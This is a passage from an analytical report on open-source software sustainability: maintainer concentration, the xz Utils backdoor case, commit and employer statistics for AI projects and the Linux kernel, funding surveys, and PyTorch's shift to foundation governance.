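Replacement cost is also a poor guide to the damage a small component can do. xz Utils, a set of compression tools included in almost every version of Linux, is a modest amount of code, and Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou left operating systems out of their data. Lasse Collin maintained xz Utils more or less alone for years, as an unpaid hobby.

In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began to send Collin useful changes. In 2022 other accounts, which nobody has linked to real people, complained on the mailing list about slow progress and pressed him to bring in another maintainer. Collin replied that he had limited capacity and that Jia Tan might take a larger role. By 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases. Two versions released in February and March 2024 contained a hidden back door that would have let its owner run commands on some Linux systems through their remote-login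 service.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the database PostgreSQL, found the backdoor by accident. He noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should, traced the delay to xz, and published his findings on 29 March 2024. The backdoored versions had reached several test and frequently updated editions of Linux, but not the stable editions that most servers run.

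A truck factor measures the risk from maintainers leaving, but here the danger came from someone joining. Anyone worried about the project's dependence on Collin would have recommended a second maintainer, and Jia Tan appeared to be a suitable one. The 2019 survival study found the same pattern among honest newcomers, with one new person, often a stranger to the project, taking over from a maintainer who had run out of time. A project with several active reviewers might have questioned the odd test files in which the attacker hid the code. Open code helped Freund, who could inspect the source and the release files without asking permission.

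### Head counts for the AI stack

The software that trains and runs AI models has many more contributors than xz. Besides PyTorch, it includes Transformers (Hugging Face's library for loading and adapting models) and vLLM (which serves a model's answers to many users at once). Ecosyste.ms, a public database of open-source projects, gives each project a "development distribution score", which is 1 minus the top author's share of commits. For example, Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / pytorch/add-annotations-github-action committers* credits the top author of a small PyTorch tool with 11 of 33 commits, so the tool's score is 0.667. A bot that updates the tool's dependencies made another 11.

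The figures for the three large projects come from Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / pytorch / pytorch*, *GitHub / huggingface / transformers* and *GitHub / vllm-project / vllm*.

| Project | Data up to | Commits | Authors | Top author's share | Fewest authors who could have half the commits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PyTorch | Mid-2025 | 79,813 | 5,024 | 3.4% | 15 |
| Transformers | May 2024 | 14,513 | 2,380 | 7% | 8 |
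| vLLM | Mid-2025 or earlier | 4,106 | 701 | 11.8% | 5 |

The last column is calculated from the one before it. If nobody has more than 3.4% of PyTorch's commits, then 14 people have at most 47.6%, so it takes at least 15 to reach half. The true number is probably a good deal higher. It is not a truck factor, because commit counts don't measure how many files would lose their last author. PyTorch's pull requests suggest a similar spread. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / pytorch / pytorch issue stats* lists 44,855 of them by November 2025, of which the 15 busiest accounts had opened 24%. By these counts PyTorch depends on many individuals, although many of them may share an employer.

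The vLLM row is badly out of date. According to vLLM (2026), the project accepted 1,918 commits in June 2026, nearly half as many as in the whole history the table covers. According to vLLM's release notes, a release from about August 2026 contained 561 commits from 242 contributors, 64 of them new.

Dashboards can make such a project look safer than it is. The Linux Foundation's *vLLM* page reports, under the heading "Bus factor", that 952 active maintainers have merge rights across the project's repositories. Even if 952 accounts do have that permission somewhere, vLLM would surely be in trouble if far fewer people left. The project's own *Committers* page lists a much smaller group with write access and the parts of the code they look after, and its *Governance Process* gives five lead maintainers responsibility for overall direction.

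For llama.cpp, which runs compressed models on laptops and other ordinary machines, anyone can do the count from the public history. After downloading the repository with Git, this command lists the past year's authors by number of commits:

`git shortlog -sn --no-merges --since="1 year ago" HEAD`

The analyst then combines entries that belong to the same person, removes bots, and counts authors from the top until their commits reach half the total. Combining entries matters because people change names and email addresses. In the median project of the 2019 study, 11% of developer identities were duplicates. Running the command again without the date limit is also useful, since a founder who dominates the full history may have done little lately. Comparing projects takes more care, because some combine each pull request into a single commit and others keep every intermediate step.

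### Coding agents and the value of a commit

All these counts are based on the assumptions that a commit takes some human effort and that its author then knows the code. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test changes on their own, have weakened both assumptions. Some agents commit under their own accounts, while others use the account of the person who started them. In the second case, someone who has barely read the code may appear in the log as a productive developer.

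Crediting agent-written files to the person who requested them can change a truck factor a lot. Suppose Ben, from the ten-file project, asks an agent to reorganise the program, and the agent replaces all ten files with new ones under his name. Ben now counts as the creator of every file, and the truck factor falls from 2 to 1, although Ana still understands the program, perhaps better than Ben. If ten volunteers had each asked an agent to write one file, the truck factor would have risen to 6, even if none of them could repair their file unaided.

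Commit totals combine people's work with agents' work, so a rising total can't be used to measure how much of the work agents do. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025) counts nearly a billion commits in 2025, 25% more than the year before. But over 36 million developers joined the site in about the same period, taking it past 180 million, also a rise of roughly 25%, so commits per registered developer hardly changed. The same problem applies to the high project totals for 2026, such as vLLM's 64 commits a day in June and the 4,415 commits (about 49 a day) that the PyTorch Foundation counted for PyTorch in the second quarter.

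Agents make it easy to propose a change, but someone still has to decide whether to accept it. A change to vLLM that works on one Nvidia chip may fail on an AMD chip or slightly alter a model's answers. The project's automatic tests ran for 13 million minutes in June, equivalent to about 300 machines running continuously. Tests catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for, so projects are increasingly short of people who can judge a change and take responsibility for it. Counting the people who approved changes over the past year, and those who can publish a release, now probably shows better who a project depends on than counting those who wrote the code. But approvals can also become a formality, particularly if maintainers have another agent read the changes.

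Some maintainers have stopped accepting outside changes. In January 2026 tldraw, a company whose drawing software has public source code, began automatically closing pull requests from outsiders. The same month, the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program found in billions of devices, stopped paying for security reports after a run of worthless AI-written ones. GitHub then added a setting that lets maintainers turn off pull requests for a repository. The small team behind SQLite, a database built into most phones, has long published its code without taking contributions from the public. Users can still copy and modify these projects' code as far as the licences allow.

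AI agents may make it easier to replace a maintainer who leaves. They can explain unfamiliar code and draft repairs, which should help with the lack of time reported by people who rescued projects in a 2019 study. But in 52% of the projects that survived in that study, all the new key developers had contributed before the old ones left. A project that turns away outside changes today will have fewer past contributors who could take over, and anyone who forks it after the maintainers leave will have to learn the code and earn users' trust from scratch.

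## Tracing who pays for open projects

A high truck factor offers little protection if a project's maintainers all work for one company, since the project could lose them all in a single budget cut. Commit histories record names and email addresses but not who paid for each piece of work, so researchers have to infer it.

### Assigning commits to employers

The simplest method is to look at the domain in the author's email address, so that a commit from a microsoft.com address counts as Microsoft's. This works well where companies require staff to use their work addresses. *Open at the Core* (Haese and Peukert, 2025), a study of Google's open browser project Chromium, reports from senior developers that Google and Microsoft generally have their staff use corporate accounts. But according to the *2024 Open Source Software Funding Report* (Boysel, Nagle and colleagues, 2024), fewer than a third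 of organisations require employees to commit from a company address, so the method misses a good deal of paid work.

Some addresses also belong to a project rather than an employer. For example, any contributor to Chromium can ask for a chromium.org address. Haese and Peukert could attribute these addresses to Google only because insiders told them that fewer than 0.02% of the commits from such addresses came from people outside the company.

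Another source is the employer that developers name on their GitHub profile. This catches people who commit from a personal address, but many leave the field blank. It also shows only their current employer, so a careless match will credit a developer's old commits to the new company whenever they change jobs. The most reliable method is to identify each contributor, find out whom they worked for and when, and keep the record up to date, which takes a lot of effort for a project with thousands of contributors.

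Suppose four people made 100 commits to a project last year. One of them, Farah, worked for company B at the time and moved to company A last month.

| Developer | Commits | Email address | Profile today | Who paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dana | 40 | Company A | Company A | Company A |
| Emil | 30 | Personal | Company A | Company A |
| Farah | 20 | Company B | Company A | Company B |
| Goran | 10 | Personal | Blank | Nobody |

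The two cheap methods give very different pictures of the same 100 commits.

| Method | Company A | Company B | Unassigned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Email domain | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Profile | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| True position | 70% | 20% | 10% (a volunteer) |

Company A looks like the largest of several supporters when commits are assigned by email address, but seems to run the project almost alone when they are assigned by profile. An analyst with only the email addresses can at least report a range that contains the true figure: company A paid for 40% of the commits if none of the unassigned ones are its own, and 80% if all of them are. Profiles give a range of 90% to 100%, which misses the true figure because the method allows for blank entries but not for wrong ones.

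### Employers in the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel has the best long-running record of who employs its contributors. For each release, LWN, a news site for Linux developers, tries to trace every contributor's affiliation and publishes each employer's share of contributions. Corbet (2026), in *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel*, counted 14,251 commits from 2,362 developers and 225 known employers in the version released in April 2026.

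| Employer | Share of commits | Share of lines changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unknown | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Intel | 10.8% | 6.2% |
| Google | 7.5% | 8.4% |
| AMD | 6.6% | 17.2% |
| Red Hat | 6.5% | 4.9% |
| Qualcomm | 5.6% | 9.0% |
| None (volunteers) | 4.2% | 2.8% |
| Meta | 3.0% | 2.5% |

The five largest known employers paid for 37% of the kernel commits. Corbet's figures give an HHI of about 0.035, equivalent to roughly 28 employers of equal size. Even if Intel had contributed every commit of unknown origin, the equivalent would still be 13 employers. Counting Red Hat as part of IBM, its owner, gives the two a combined 8.3% and puts them ahead of Google, but barely changes the HHI. No single company's withdrawal would stop work on the kernel as a whole.

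Some parts of the kernel depend heavily on one company. AMD ranks first by lines changed, mainly because of its graphics driver, and one developer's changes to that driver make up nearly half of AMD's total. If AMD stopped paying, users of its graphics chips would notice long before anyone else. Neither measure reflects effort well. In *More development statistics*, a kernel developer recalls that routine code tidying put him in the top ten, and that most of his managers were delighted. He recommends also calculating figures for individual subsystems.

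Employer concentration in the Linux kernel has probably changed little in a decade, if the "unknown" and "none" rows are counted the same way in both periods. The Linux Foundation's *The Top 10 Developers and Companies Contributing to the Linux Kernel* put the share of the ten largest companies in 2015–16 at nearly 57%. The ten largest companies in version 7.0 have 49%. But the foundation must have counted "none" or "unknown", and probably both, among its ten. Intel, Red Hat and the engineering group Linaro had 25% between them in the earlier period, and no other company had more than 4%, so ten companies could not have reached 57%. With both rows included, the ten largest rows for version 7.0 account for 60%.

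It is also unclear whether volunteers are disappearing. Their recorded share fell from 7.7% in 2015–16 to 4.2%, but the unknown share rose from 6.8% to 11.7%, and some of the unknown developers are surely volunteers whom LWN could not trace. Corbet links the growth of this group to a surge in newcomers, which has continued. *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that version 7.3, released in October 2026, had 18,765 commits from 3,021 developers, including 807 first-time contributors.

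AI tools may explain part of this. Only 31 commits in version 7.0 were tagged as AI-assisted, although Corbet thinks many contributors leave the tag out. OMG! Ubuntu (2026), citing LWN's count, reported that about 5% of commits in version 7.2 were tagged. As people write more code with AI, a company's share of commits becomes a weaker measure of how many developers it pays.

### What organisations report spending

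Researchers can also ask organisations what they spend. GitHub, the Linux Foundation and academics at Harvard and elsewhere ran a survey between June and October 2024 and received 501 responses. Most came through the Linux Foundation's and GitHub's own channels, and the respondents were mainly technology businesses in North America and Europe. Only 159 gave enough detail for Boysel and colleagues to put a value on their support. Those 159 contributed $1.7 billion a year, 86% in staff time and 14% in cash.

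The researchers estimated the value of staff time by multiplying the number of employees who work on open source by the share of their time they spend on it, by 1,920 hours a year and by $45 an hour. One full-time developer therefore counts as $86,400. Respondents chose the number of employees from ranges such as "1 to 5", and the researchers used the midpoint.

One respondent's staff time came to $622 million, which is equivalent to 7,200 full-time developers and makes up 43% of the labour total. The published summary figures are enough to calculate an HHI for all 112 organisations that reported labour, because the index equals (1 + (standard deviation / mean)²) / n:

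HHI = (1 + (63.2 / 12.9)²) / 112 ≈ 0.22

That is equivalent to about 4.5 contributors of equal size. The survey sample is much more concentrated than the kernel, though one respondent's answers to a few multiple-choice questions account for most of the index. Without that respondent's labour, the split would be 78% staff time and 22% cash, so companies would still be giving mostly working hours.

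The typical respondent gives far less than the average. The median contribution was $345,600 in labour, or four full-time developers, and $175,000 in cash. The report adds these to get $520,600 for a median organisation. That sum is not really a median, because the two figures come from partly different groups of organisations, and an organisation that gives a typical amount of labour may not give a typical amount of cash.

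Organisations also know little about their labour contributions, which make up the larger part of their support. Of the 325 that described what kind of contributions they make, 55% could give a figure for total financial support but only 20% could give one for total labour hours. The 47 usable direct answers about hours are worth $9.1 million in total, an average of $194,000 per organisation, compared with $12.9 million under the preferred method. Large contributors may have skipped the question about hours. Respondents may also overstate how much time their colleagues spend on open source when they answer in percentages.

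The report's headline figure, $7.7 billion a year from organisations worldwide, depends on several further assumptions. The researchers matched GitHub commits to organisations by email domain and found 21,399 organisations that had made at least five commits in a year. Multiplying the survey average by that number would have given over $225 billion, about as much as all software developers in the United States earn. So they drew repeated samples from the responses, weighted so that the mix of large and small contributors resembled that in the commit data. They also assumed that one in ten of the organisations gives cash.

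Other assumptions about wages and the number of organisations give totals from $2.9 billion to $10.1 billion. That range doesn't include the error in the email method itself. A company whose staff commit from personal addresses is undercounted or missed entirely, which probably makes the estimate too low. Boysel and colleagues also cite an estimate of $37.8 billion for the United States alone in 2019, from a study that covered 7.6 million public repositories and was not limited to organisations' spending. It is safe to conclude that companies put billions of dollars a year into open source, mostly as wages, but any more exact figure depends on the method.

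### Acquisitions, sponsorship and public money in AI

Some AI companies have gone beyond paying for contributions and bought the firms that make the tools. On 19 March, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would acquire Astral, a startup whose open-source tools install, check and format code written in Python, the main programming language of AI research. Astral reported hundreds of millions of downloads a month. Willison (2026), in *Thoughts on OpenAI acquiring Astral and uv/ruff/ty*, described the tools as "increasingly load-bearing" for Python programmers. The companies did not disclose the terms (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI acquires open-source Python tooling startup Astral*, 2026), and the deal had not closed when they announced it (Bloomberg, *OpenAI to Acquire Startup Astral, Expanding Push Into Coding*, 2026). Anthropic had announced a similar purchase in December 2025, of the company behind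 Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code.

These purchases hardly affect concentration within each project. If Astral's employees wrote nearly all of the code before the deal and OpenAI's employees write it afterwards, the project still has one dominant employer and the same HHI. But there are now fewer independent employers across the AI stack, and the employer's interests have changed. Astral was a startup that needed to turn its tools into a business, while OpenAI wants them to improve Codex, its coding agent, and the whole Astral team is joining the Codex group. Both companies promised that OpenAI would keep supporting the open-source versions. A richer owner may well pay for more maintenance than a startup could afford, but it may also give priority to whatever helps the coding agent it sells.

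Sponsorship involves much smaller sums. OpenAI's direct sponsorship of $160,000 in June 2026 would pay fewer than two developers for a year at the survey's rate of $86,400, and fewer still at the salaries AI companies offer. Top-level Linux Foundation membership costs $500,000 a year, which would pay nearly six developers at the survey's rate. In the funding survey, the largest share of cash went to contractors, ahead of foundations and individual maintainers, so even financial support often pays for someone's working time.

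Public funding is small compared with the corporate total. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which uses federal money to maintain widely used open-source components, had committed more than €20 million to about 60 projects by late 2024, roughly two years after it began. The 133 organisations that reported cash in the funding survey gave about ten times as much in a single year, and their staff time was worth far more than the cash. A public grant can still be large for an individual project. In 2023, the agency gave €1 million to GNOME, a desktop system for Linux.

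Public money also goes to work that companies tend to neglect. One respondent to the funding survey complained that funders like to pay for new features but not for basic maintenance. Security audits made up only 6% of the kinds of code contribution organisations reported, compared with 19% for new features. A project may look well funded by total spending but still have nobody whose job is to fix old bugs.

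### Why companies pay

Osborne (2024), in *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence*, studied 43 AI software projects that companies had donated to the Linux Foundation. He used the companies' technical pitches from before the donation, their blog posts from afterwards, a questionnaire and interviews. The companies hoped to attract outside contributors, lower their development costs and influence industry standards. They gave up sole control to achieve this, because other firms and volunteers are reluctant to work for free on a project that one company can redirect at will. In many cases, individual developers inside the company pushed for the donation.

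Osborne's findings draw on pitches and blog posts, which are written to persuade, and on a sample of donated projects, which can't explain why other companies keep theirs. But the findings fit what executives have told investors. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the wide use of PyTorch "very valuable for us" because Meta could more easily adopt outside research built with it. A company with this motive has good reason to keep paying for a framework after donating it, at least while the company still uses it.

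A more ordinary reason to contribute is to avoid extra work. A company that alters an open-source component for its own use can offer the change to the project or maintain a private fork, which it must update whenever the original changes. In a Linux Foundation survey of 567 organisations in November 2025, the average respondent maintained 86 private forks and spent about 60 hours on each per release, a total of 5,160 hours, or more than two and a half developer-years. Respondents also put the benefits of contributing at 2.5 times the costs, and at 4.8 times for contributions to foundations. These are respondents' own estimates, and a foundation ran the survey, so they are better evidence of companies' beliefs about the benefits than of the actual benefits.

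Until 2018, Microsoft developed its own engine for the Edge browser. It then rebuilt Edge on Chromium, Google's open code. Haese and Peukert found that the average gap between releases fell from 203 days to 53. Edge caught up with Google's Chrome in the number of web features it supported, and its market share rose by more than four percentage points relative to browsers built on other engines. But Microsoft gave up 16 of the 17 features that only Edge had offered, and pages loaded more slowly than in the old version. Microsoft now pays engineers to work on a project that its main competitor leads. OpenAI's Atlas browser, released in October 2025, also relies on Chromium.

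### What happens when a company joins

Critics worry that paid staff will crowd out other contributors. Volunteers may lose interest once a company's employees do most of the work, or resent helping the company for free. Haese and Peukert tested this on 13,740 AI repositories on GitHub. They classified a repository as a company project if a company made a commit in its first month, and as a community project otherwise. They then compared activity before and after a new company's first commit. They defined external contributors as those who belonged to neither the original owner nor the new company.

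External contributions rose in both company and community projects, and so did the owners' own contributions. The researchers added one to each monthly commit count before taking the logarithm, because zero has no logarithm. Their estimates imply that external commits plus one rose by about 95% in company projects and about 77% in community projects. For example, a community project that had been getting one external commit a month would now get about two and a half. Haese and Peukert stress in a later summary for the website ProMarket that the increase lasted throughout the following year.

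This is good evidence against the idea that outsiders generally leave when a company arrives, but much weaker evidence that the company attracted them. The statistical model controls for permanent differences between repositories and for trends that affect all of them, such as a general boom in AI, but not for events that affect one repository at a particular time. Suppose a small library suddenly becomes the easiest way to run a popular new AI model. Companies and hobbyists will both start sending changes within weeks, and external commits will rise after the first company's arrival even if that company influenced no one.

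Two details of the method add to the doubt. The external group can include employees of other companies, so its growth doesn't necessarily mean more volunteers. When Haese and Peukert compared Chromium with the Linux kernel as a check, the results from the model with the "plus one" logarithm conflicted with those from two models that used the plain number of commits. They acknowledge that the transformation performed poorly there, but their estimates for the AI repositories also rely on it.

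Microsoft's move to Chromium is closer to a test of cause, because a sudden burst of activity in Chromium probably didn't prompt it. Microsoft switched because its own browser lacked features, and the announcement in December 2018 surprised the industry. External contributions to Chromium also rose, but only by 6%. Some of the new contributors had worked on Microsoft's other open projects, which suggests that a company can bring outside contributors with it. This small rise is probably a better guide to the effect of a company's arrival than the large rise in the AI repositories, although Chromium is a single project that already had a powerful corporate owner.

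A project can also become more concentrated while outsiders contribute more. Suppose outsiders make 20 of a project's 40 monthly commits before a company joins. Afterwards, outsiders make 30, the owner makes 25 and the new company makes 45. Outsiders' commits have risen by half, but their share has fallen from 50% to 30%. An analyst needs the shares as well as the totals to judge how far a project depends on one employer.

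A study of companies joining also doesn't show what happens when one leaves or cuts back, which is the main danger for a project whose developers all work for one company. PyTorch provides some evidence. After Meta handed governance to the Linux Foundation, its contributions fell and chip makers' contributions rose. Chip makers need PyTorch to run well on their products, so they had a reason to contribute more. A small library that every company uses but none depends on for sales might not find a new sponsor so easily.

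## Finding out who decides

Meta's employees have written most of PyTorch's code, but a foundation with a board of rival companies has formally been in charge of the project since September 2022. A count of commits by employer would barely show that change, because it measures who does the work. An analyst who wants to find out who decides has to read the project's rules and check whether people follow them.

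### A governance checklist

| Question | Where to look | Why it matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can merge changes into the main version? | Governance page, list of committers, recent pull requests | They can keep a change out, whoever wrote it |
| Who appoints and removes maintainers? | Governance page, foundation charter | Whoever appoints the maintainers can replace them |
| Who employs the maintainers? | Profiles, email addresses | An employer can move them to other work |
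| Who owns the trademark? | Website footer, trademark policy | A copy of the code has to find another name |
| Who can change the licence? | Licence file, contributor agreement | New versions may come with harsher terms |
| Who owns the test machines? | Test settings, list of sponsors | Nobody notices when a change breaks an untested chip |
| Who sets the roadmap, and where? | Public proposals, meeting notes | Outsiders learn late about decisions made in private |

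Many companies ask outside contributors to sign a contributor licence agreement, which gives the company its own rights in their code, often including the right to publish it under different terms. In September 2022, Meta and Google required one for their AI frameworks, but Hugging Face did not require one for Transformers. Not having an agreement protects contributors little if the project's licence is permissive, because anyone, including the owner, can build a more restricted product on the existing code. Hugging Face changed the licence of another project, text-generation-inference, from the permissive Apache 2.0 to a restrictive one. A contributor from a start-up recalled that his company and a handful of others forked the project, and that his company stopped contributing to any of Hugging Face's software.

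Descriptions of a project can mislead readers about who makes decisions. Yue and Nagle, citing a developer's blog and the project's documentation, report that when Meta ran PyTorch, only its employees could complete a merge, because the public repository was a copy of one inside the company. Most public accounts of how Meta ran the project stressed open, technical argument. Yue and Nagle found the same arrangement in July 2024, almost two years after the handover. Documentation often lags behind practice, so it is worth checking who approved and merged the last few hundred pull requests.

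### Three projects with one host each

*Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects* (Osborne, Ye and colleagues, 2024) compared three AI projects while a single company still ran each of them: PyTorch under Meta, its rival TensorFlow under Google, and Transformers under Hugging Face. The study collected every commit up to 12 September 2022, removed bots, merged duplicate identities, and matched developers to employers using email addresses, profiles and manual searches. The host company wrote about 80% of commits in each project, and this share stayed fairly steady over time.

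| | PyTorch | TensorFlow | Transformers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Host's share of companies' commits | 84% | 85% | 91% |
| Host's share of companies' changed lines | 84% | 34% | 94% |
| Host's share of regular developers | 61% | 48% | 32% |
| Fewest developers with half the commits | 43 | 78 | 5 |
| Centralisation of the network, 2022 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Clustering of the network, 2022 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.48 |

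The top two rows leave out volunteers and people whose employer the researchers could not identify, which is why the commit shares exceed 80%. "Regular" developers made at least five commits. These shares give each project an effective number of employers below two, compared with about 28 for the Linux kernel.

The projects differ more in how outside companies work with each other. Osborne and colleagues count two companies as collaborating if their employees changed the same file during the same release cycle. Centralisation is close to 1 when all these links run through one company, and clustering is high when companies that share a collaborator also work with each other. In PyTorch and TensorFlow, chip makers and cloud companies edited many of the same files, while in Transformers, most outside companies collaborated only with Hugging Face.

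The network figures don't measure power. PyTorch had the least centralised network of the three in 2022, when only Meta's employees could merge changes. This may be partly because of how the code is laid out. Two companies that add separate models to Transformers have little reason to touch each other's files, while two chip makers adapting PyTorch may both need to edit its core. Shares of changed lines don't measure power either. Google wrote only 34% of TensorFlow's, because Nvidia, Intel, IBM and others added a lot of code in relatively few commits, but Google planned the project through an internal process that outsiders could not see.

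The researchers also interviewed ten developers from outside the host companies. An engineer who had worked on PyTorch for a chip company described regular private meetings with Meta, in which the two sides compared upcoming releases and priorities. If a bug in AMD's code slowed his team down, it would ask Meta to confine AMD to its own part of the code. Meta thus acted as a referee between competitors, a role that commit counts don't show. Meta also paid Quansight, a software consultancy, to work on PyTorch. Quansight made 5% of companies' commits to the project, more than any other outside company, and counting them with Meta's raises Meta's share from 84% to 89%.

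Only ten of the 350 people the researchers emailed took part, and only two of those ten had worked on Transformers. Their accounts are good evidence that private channels existed, but they can't show how often people used them to make decisions.

### Why chip makers had most to fear from Meta

In September 2022, Meta handed PyTorch over to a new PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, which changed control rights but not access rights. Economists call such an event a natural experiment because it changes one condition and leaves others alone without a researcher arranging it. Yue and Nagle used the handover to test whether outside companies had been holding back for fear of hold-up.

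Chip makers were the most exposed to hold-up because they had the worst alternatives. If Meta had dropped support for AMD's chips, AMD could have maintained a private version of PyTorch, but its customers wanted the one that everyone else used. A company that built an app with PyTorch was less exposed. It relied on commands shared by thousands of other users, which Meta was unlikely to change much, and PyTorch's licence let the company keep using them.

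The theory therefore predicts that chip makers will respond more strongly than other companies when the owner gives up control. It also predicts that the owner will do less, because it has less influence over the result. So a transfer of control may move effort from one company to others without increasing the total.

### What happened after the handover

Yue and Nagle followed 4,138 contributors to PyTorch and its related repositories from April 2020 to September 2023. About a third worked for Meta, which made over 70% of the commits. They also report that 72 outside companies made 7.19% of commits, but this figure is probably too low, because Nvidia and Quansight alone made 7,731 commits in the period, compared with Meta's 52,851. If Meta made more than 70% of the total, those two companies made more than 10%. In another table, which covers the project's whole history up to 2024, the share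 is 17.9% for outside companies and 71% for Meta.

The main outcome is whether a contributor made at least one commit in a given month. Yue and Nagle treat April to September 2022 as a transition, since Meta had by then told some companies about its plans in private. Their estimates imply these average monthly rates:

| Group | Before | Transition | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No known company | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.4% |
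| All outside companies | 11.2% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Chip makers | 9.9% | 18.0% | 20.2% |
| Other outside companies | 12.0% | 12.1% | 10.7% |
| Meta | 12.1% | 15.8% | 12.4% |

The researchers used difference in differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group of interest, because a simple before-and-after comparison would also include the effects of anything else that made PyTorch more popular. Chip makers' rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, and the rate for the comparison group, people with no known company, rose by 0.8, so the estimated effect on chip makers is 9.4 points. For all outside companies, whose rate rose by 3.9 points, the estimate is 3.1 points.

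The paper reports these results as rises of 25.7% for outside companies and 47.1% for chip makers, but both percentages use the later rate as their base. Measured the usual way, from the earlier rate, participation rose by about 35% among outside companies and roughly doubled among chip makers.

The rise among chip makers is statistically significant, but the rise among outside companies as a whole is not, because the other outside companies did slightly less than before. Meta's decline is mostly a return from a peak, since its rate after the handover was about the same as its average for the two years before the transition. Relative to people with no known company, Meta's decline is statistically significant only if the comparison starts in May 2020 or later instead of April 2020. Overall activity hardly grew, despite the publicity around the new foundation.

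ChatGPT's release soon after the handover could have drawn chip makers to AI software in general. To check this, Yue and Nagle ran the same comparison on TensorFlow, which Google continued to control. Chip makers' participation there fell at about the same rate as other companies'. Subtracting TensorFlow's result from PyTorch's leaves an effect of 9.8 points, so a general boom in AI is an unlikely explanation.

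### How much the experiment proves about control

The pattern fits the hold-up theory well. If the change of governance had merely made PyTorch look more welcoming, it should have attracted app developers too. Nvidia was the only chip maker that contributed less afterwards, but the theory can also explain this. Until March 2021, PyTorch gave full official support only to Nvidia's graphics chips, so Nvidia had less to fear from Meta and perhaps some influence to lose. Yue and Nagle offer this explanation, which came after the results were known, as speculation.

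The timing is harder to explain. Most of the chip makers' increase came during the transition, before the public announcement. That makes sense for companies Meta had already approached, presumably including the members of the first board. But chip makers outside that board increased their participation more, by about 9.7 points during the transition compared with 7.3 for those on it. No record shows whom Meta approached, so some of them may have heard about the plan. They may also have had new chips to support, or have decided that PyTorch had beaten TensorFlow.

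The TensorFlow comparison can't fully rule out this last possibility. Yue and Nagle point out that very few individuals moved from one framework to the other, but a company can shift its effort by assigning different people. When the analysis covers only PyTorch's main repository, the estimate also shrinks to 6.3 points and is significant only at the 10% level. This matters because the Linux Foundation took technical control of only that repository. Nearly all of Google's commits, for example, went to a separate repository that makes PyTorch run on Google's own chips.

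The experiment is decent evidence that companies care who controls the software they depend on, and that they invest more when one company can no longer decide alone. It doesn't show that Meta had ever mistreated a chip maker, because the fear of hold-up is enough to discourage investment. It also doesn't show that Meta lost its hold on the code. Meta promised in *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022) that a diverse board would make decisions openly, but the board dealt with business matters and some strategic disputes, such as which chips to support. Although Meta could no longer settle those disputes alone, the existing maintainers kept technical leadership, and Meta kept most of the people who understood the code.

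### The PyTorch Foundation in 2026

The foundation began accepting other projects in April 2025 and now hosts six. *오픈소스 AI의 미래를 이끌다*, a post by the Korean PyTorch user group (파이토치 한국 사용자 모임), lists them. Besides PyTorch and vLLM, they are DeepSpeed, which helps to train large models on many chips; Ray, which spreads AI work across machines; Helion, which is for writing the low-level routines that run on a chip; and Safetensors, a file format for model weights that came from Hugging Face. Each move can reduce a single company's control over a project. Together, the moves also put a large part of the open AI stack under one organisation, so its charter now affects many more users than it did in 2022.

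Members join the PyTorch Foundation as Platinum, Gold, Silver or Associate members. The first board consisted of Meta, AMD, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Recent Platinum members are more varied. The foundation announced the online-shopping company Shopify in July 2026 and the British cloud company Nscale in October. Between those announcements, Alibaba Cloud and the Chinese chip maker Cambricon also joined as Platinum members and Ant Group joined as a Gold member, according to Futurum Group's *PyTorch Foundation Deepens Chinese AI Ecosystem Ties*. Associate members include universities such as Carnegie Mellon and Monash. Only the charter can show which tiers have a vote and on what.

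Outsiders also can't easily tell who controls the test machines. Collier's *Co-Evolution*, an April 2026 slide deck by the foundation's executive director, describes PyTorch's testing system as "community managed". White's *CTO Keynote*, from the same conference, marks the working group on test infrastructure "members", unlike the other groups. If that means only paying members can take part, a small chip company outside the foundation may find it harder to get its hardware tested. Collier argues that any new chip for training AI has to work with PyTorch, so influence over testing may be more valuable than a seat on a marketing committee.

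Collier counts more than 12,000 contributors from over 2,000 organisations. These totals are no guide to how evenly the work is spread, and no employer shares more recent than Yue and Nagle's seem to have been published. Anyone with a copy of the repository can get a rough update by listing the most common email domains among the past year's commits:

`git log --no-merges --since="1 year ago" --format=%ae | sed 's/.*@//' | sort | uniq -c | sort -rn | head -20`

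The result will probably overstate Meta's lead over other companies. In Yue and Nagle's data, about 15% of the addresses that Meta's contributors used were personal or otherwise ambiguous, compared with 31% for chip makers and 37% for other companies.

### Who decides how an open model is trained

A chip maker that wants PyTorch to work differently can propose a change, which may appear in the next release. Outsiders' improvements to an open language model usually go into derivatives, not the original. The developer makes the important decisions before or during training, and the public normally sees the model only afterwards.

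Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language model projects for *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* and found five ways of organising the projects.

| Form | Examples | Who decides about training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One company | Llama (Meta), SmolLM (Hugging Face) | Company staff, sometimes with chosen partners |
| One research institute | OLMo (Ai2), SEA-LION (AI Singapore) | The institute, though partners and donors have some influence |
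| Several organisations | OpenGPT-X (ten German partners) | The partners, under a joint agreement |
| Volunteers with a non-profit sponsor | Pythia (EleutherAI), Bielik (SpeakLeash), Aya (Cohere for AI) | A core team, with volunteers leading some of the work |
| Volunteers with a company sponsor | BLOOM (BigScience, coordinated by Hugging Face) | A broad community, with strong influence from the company |

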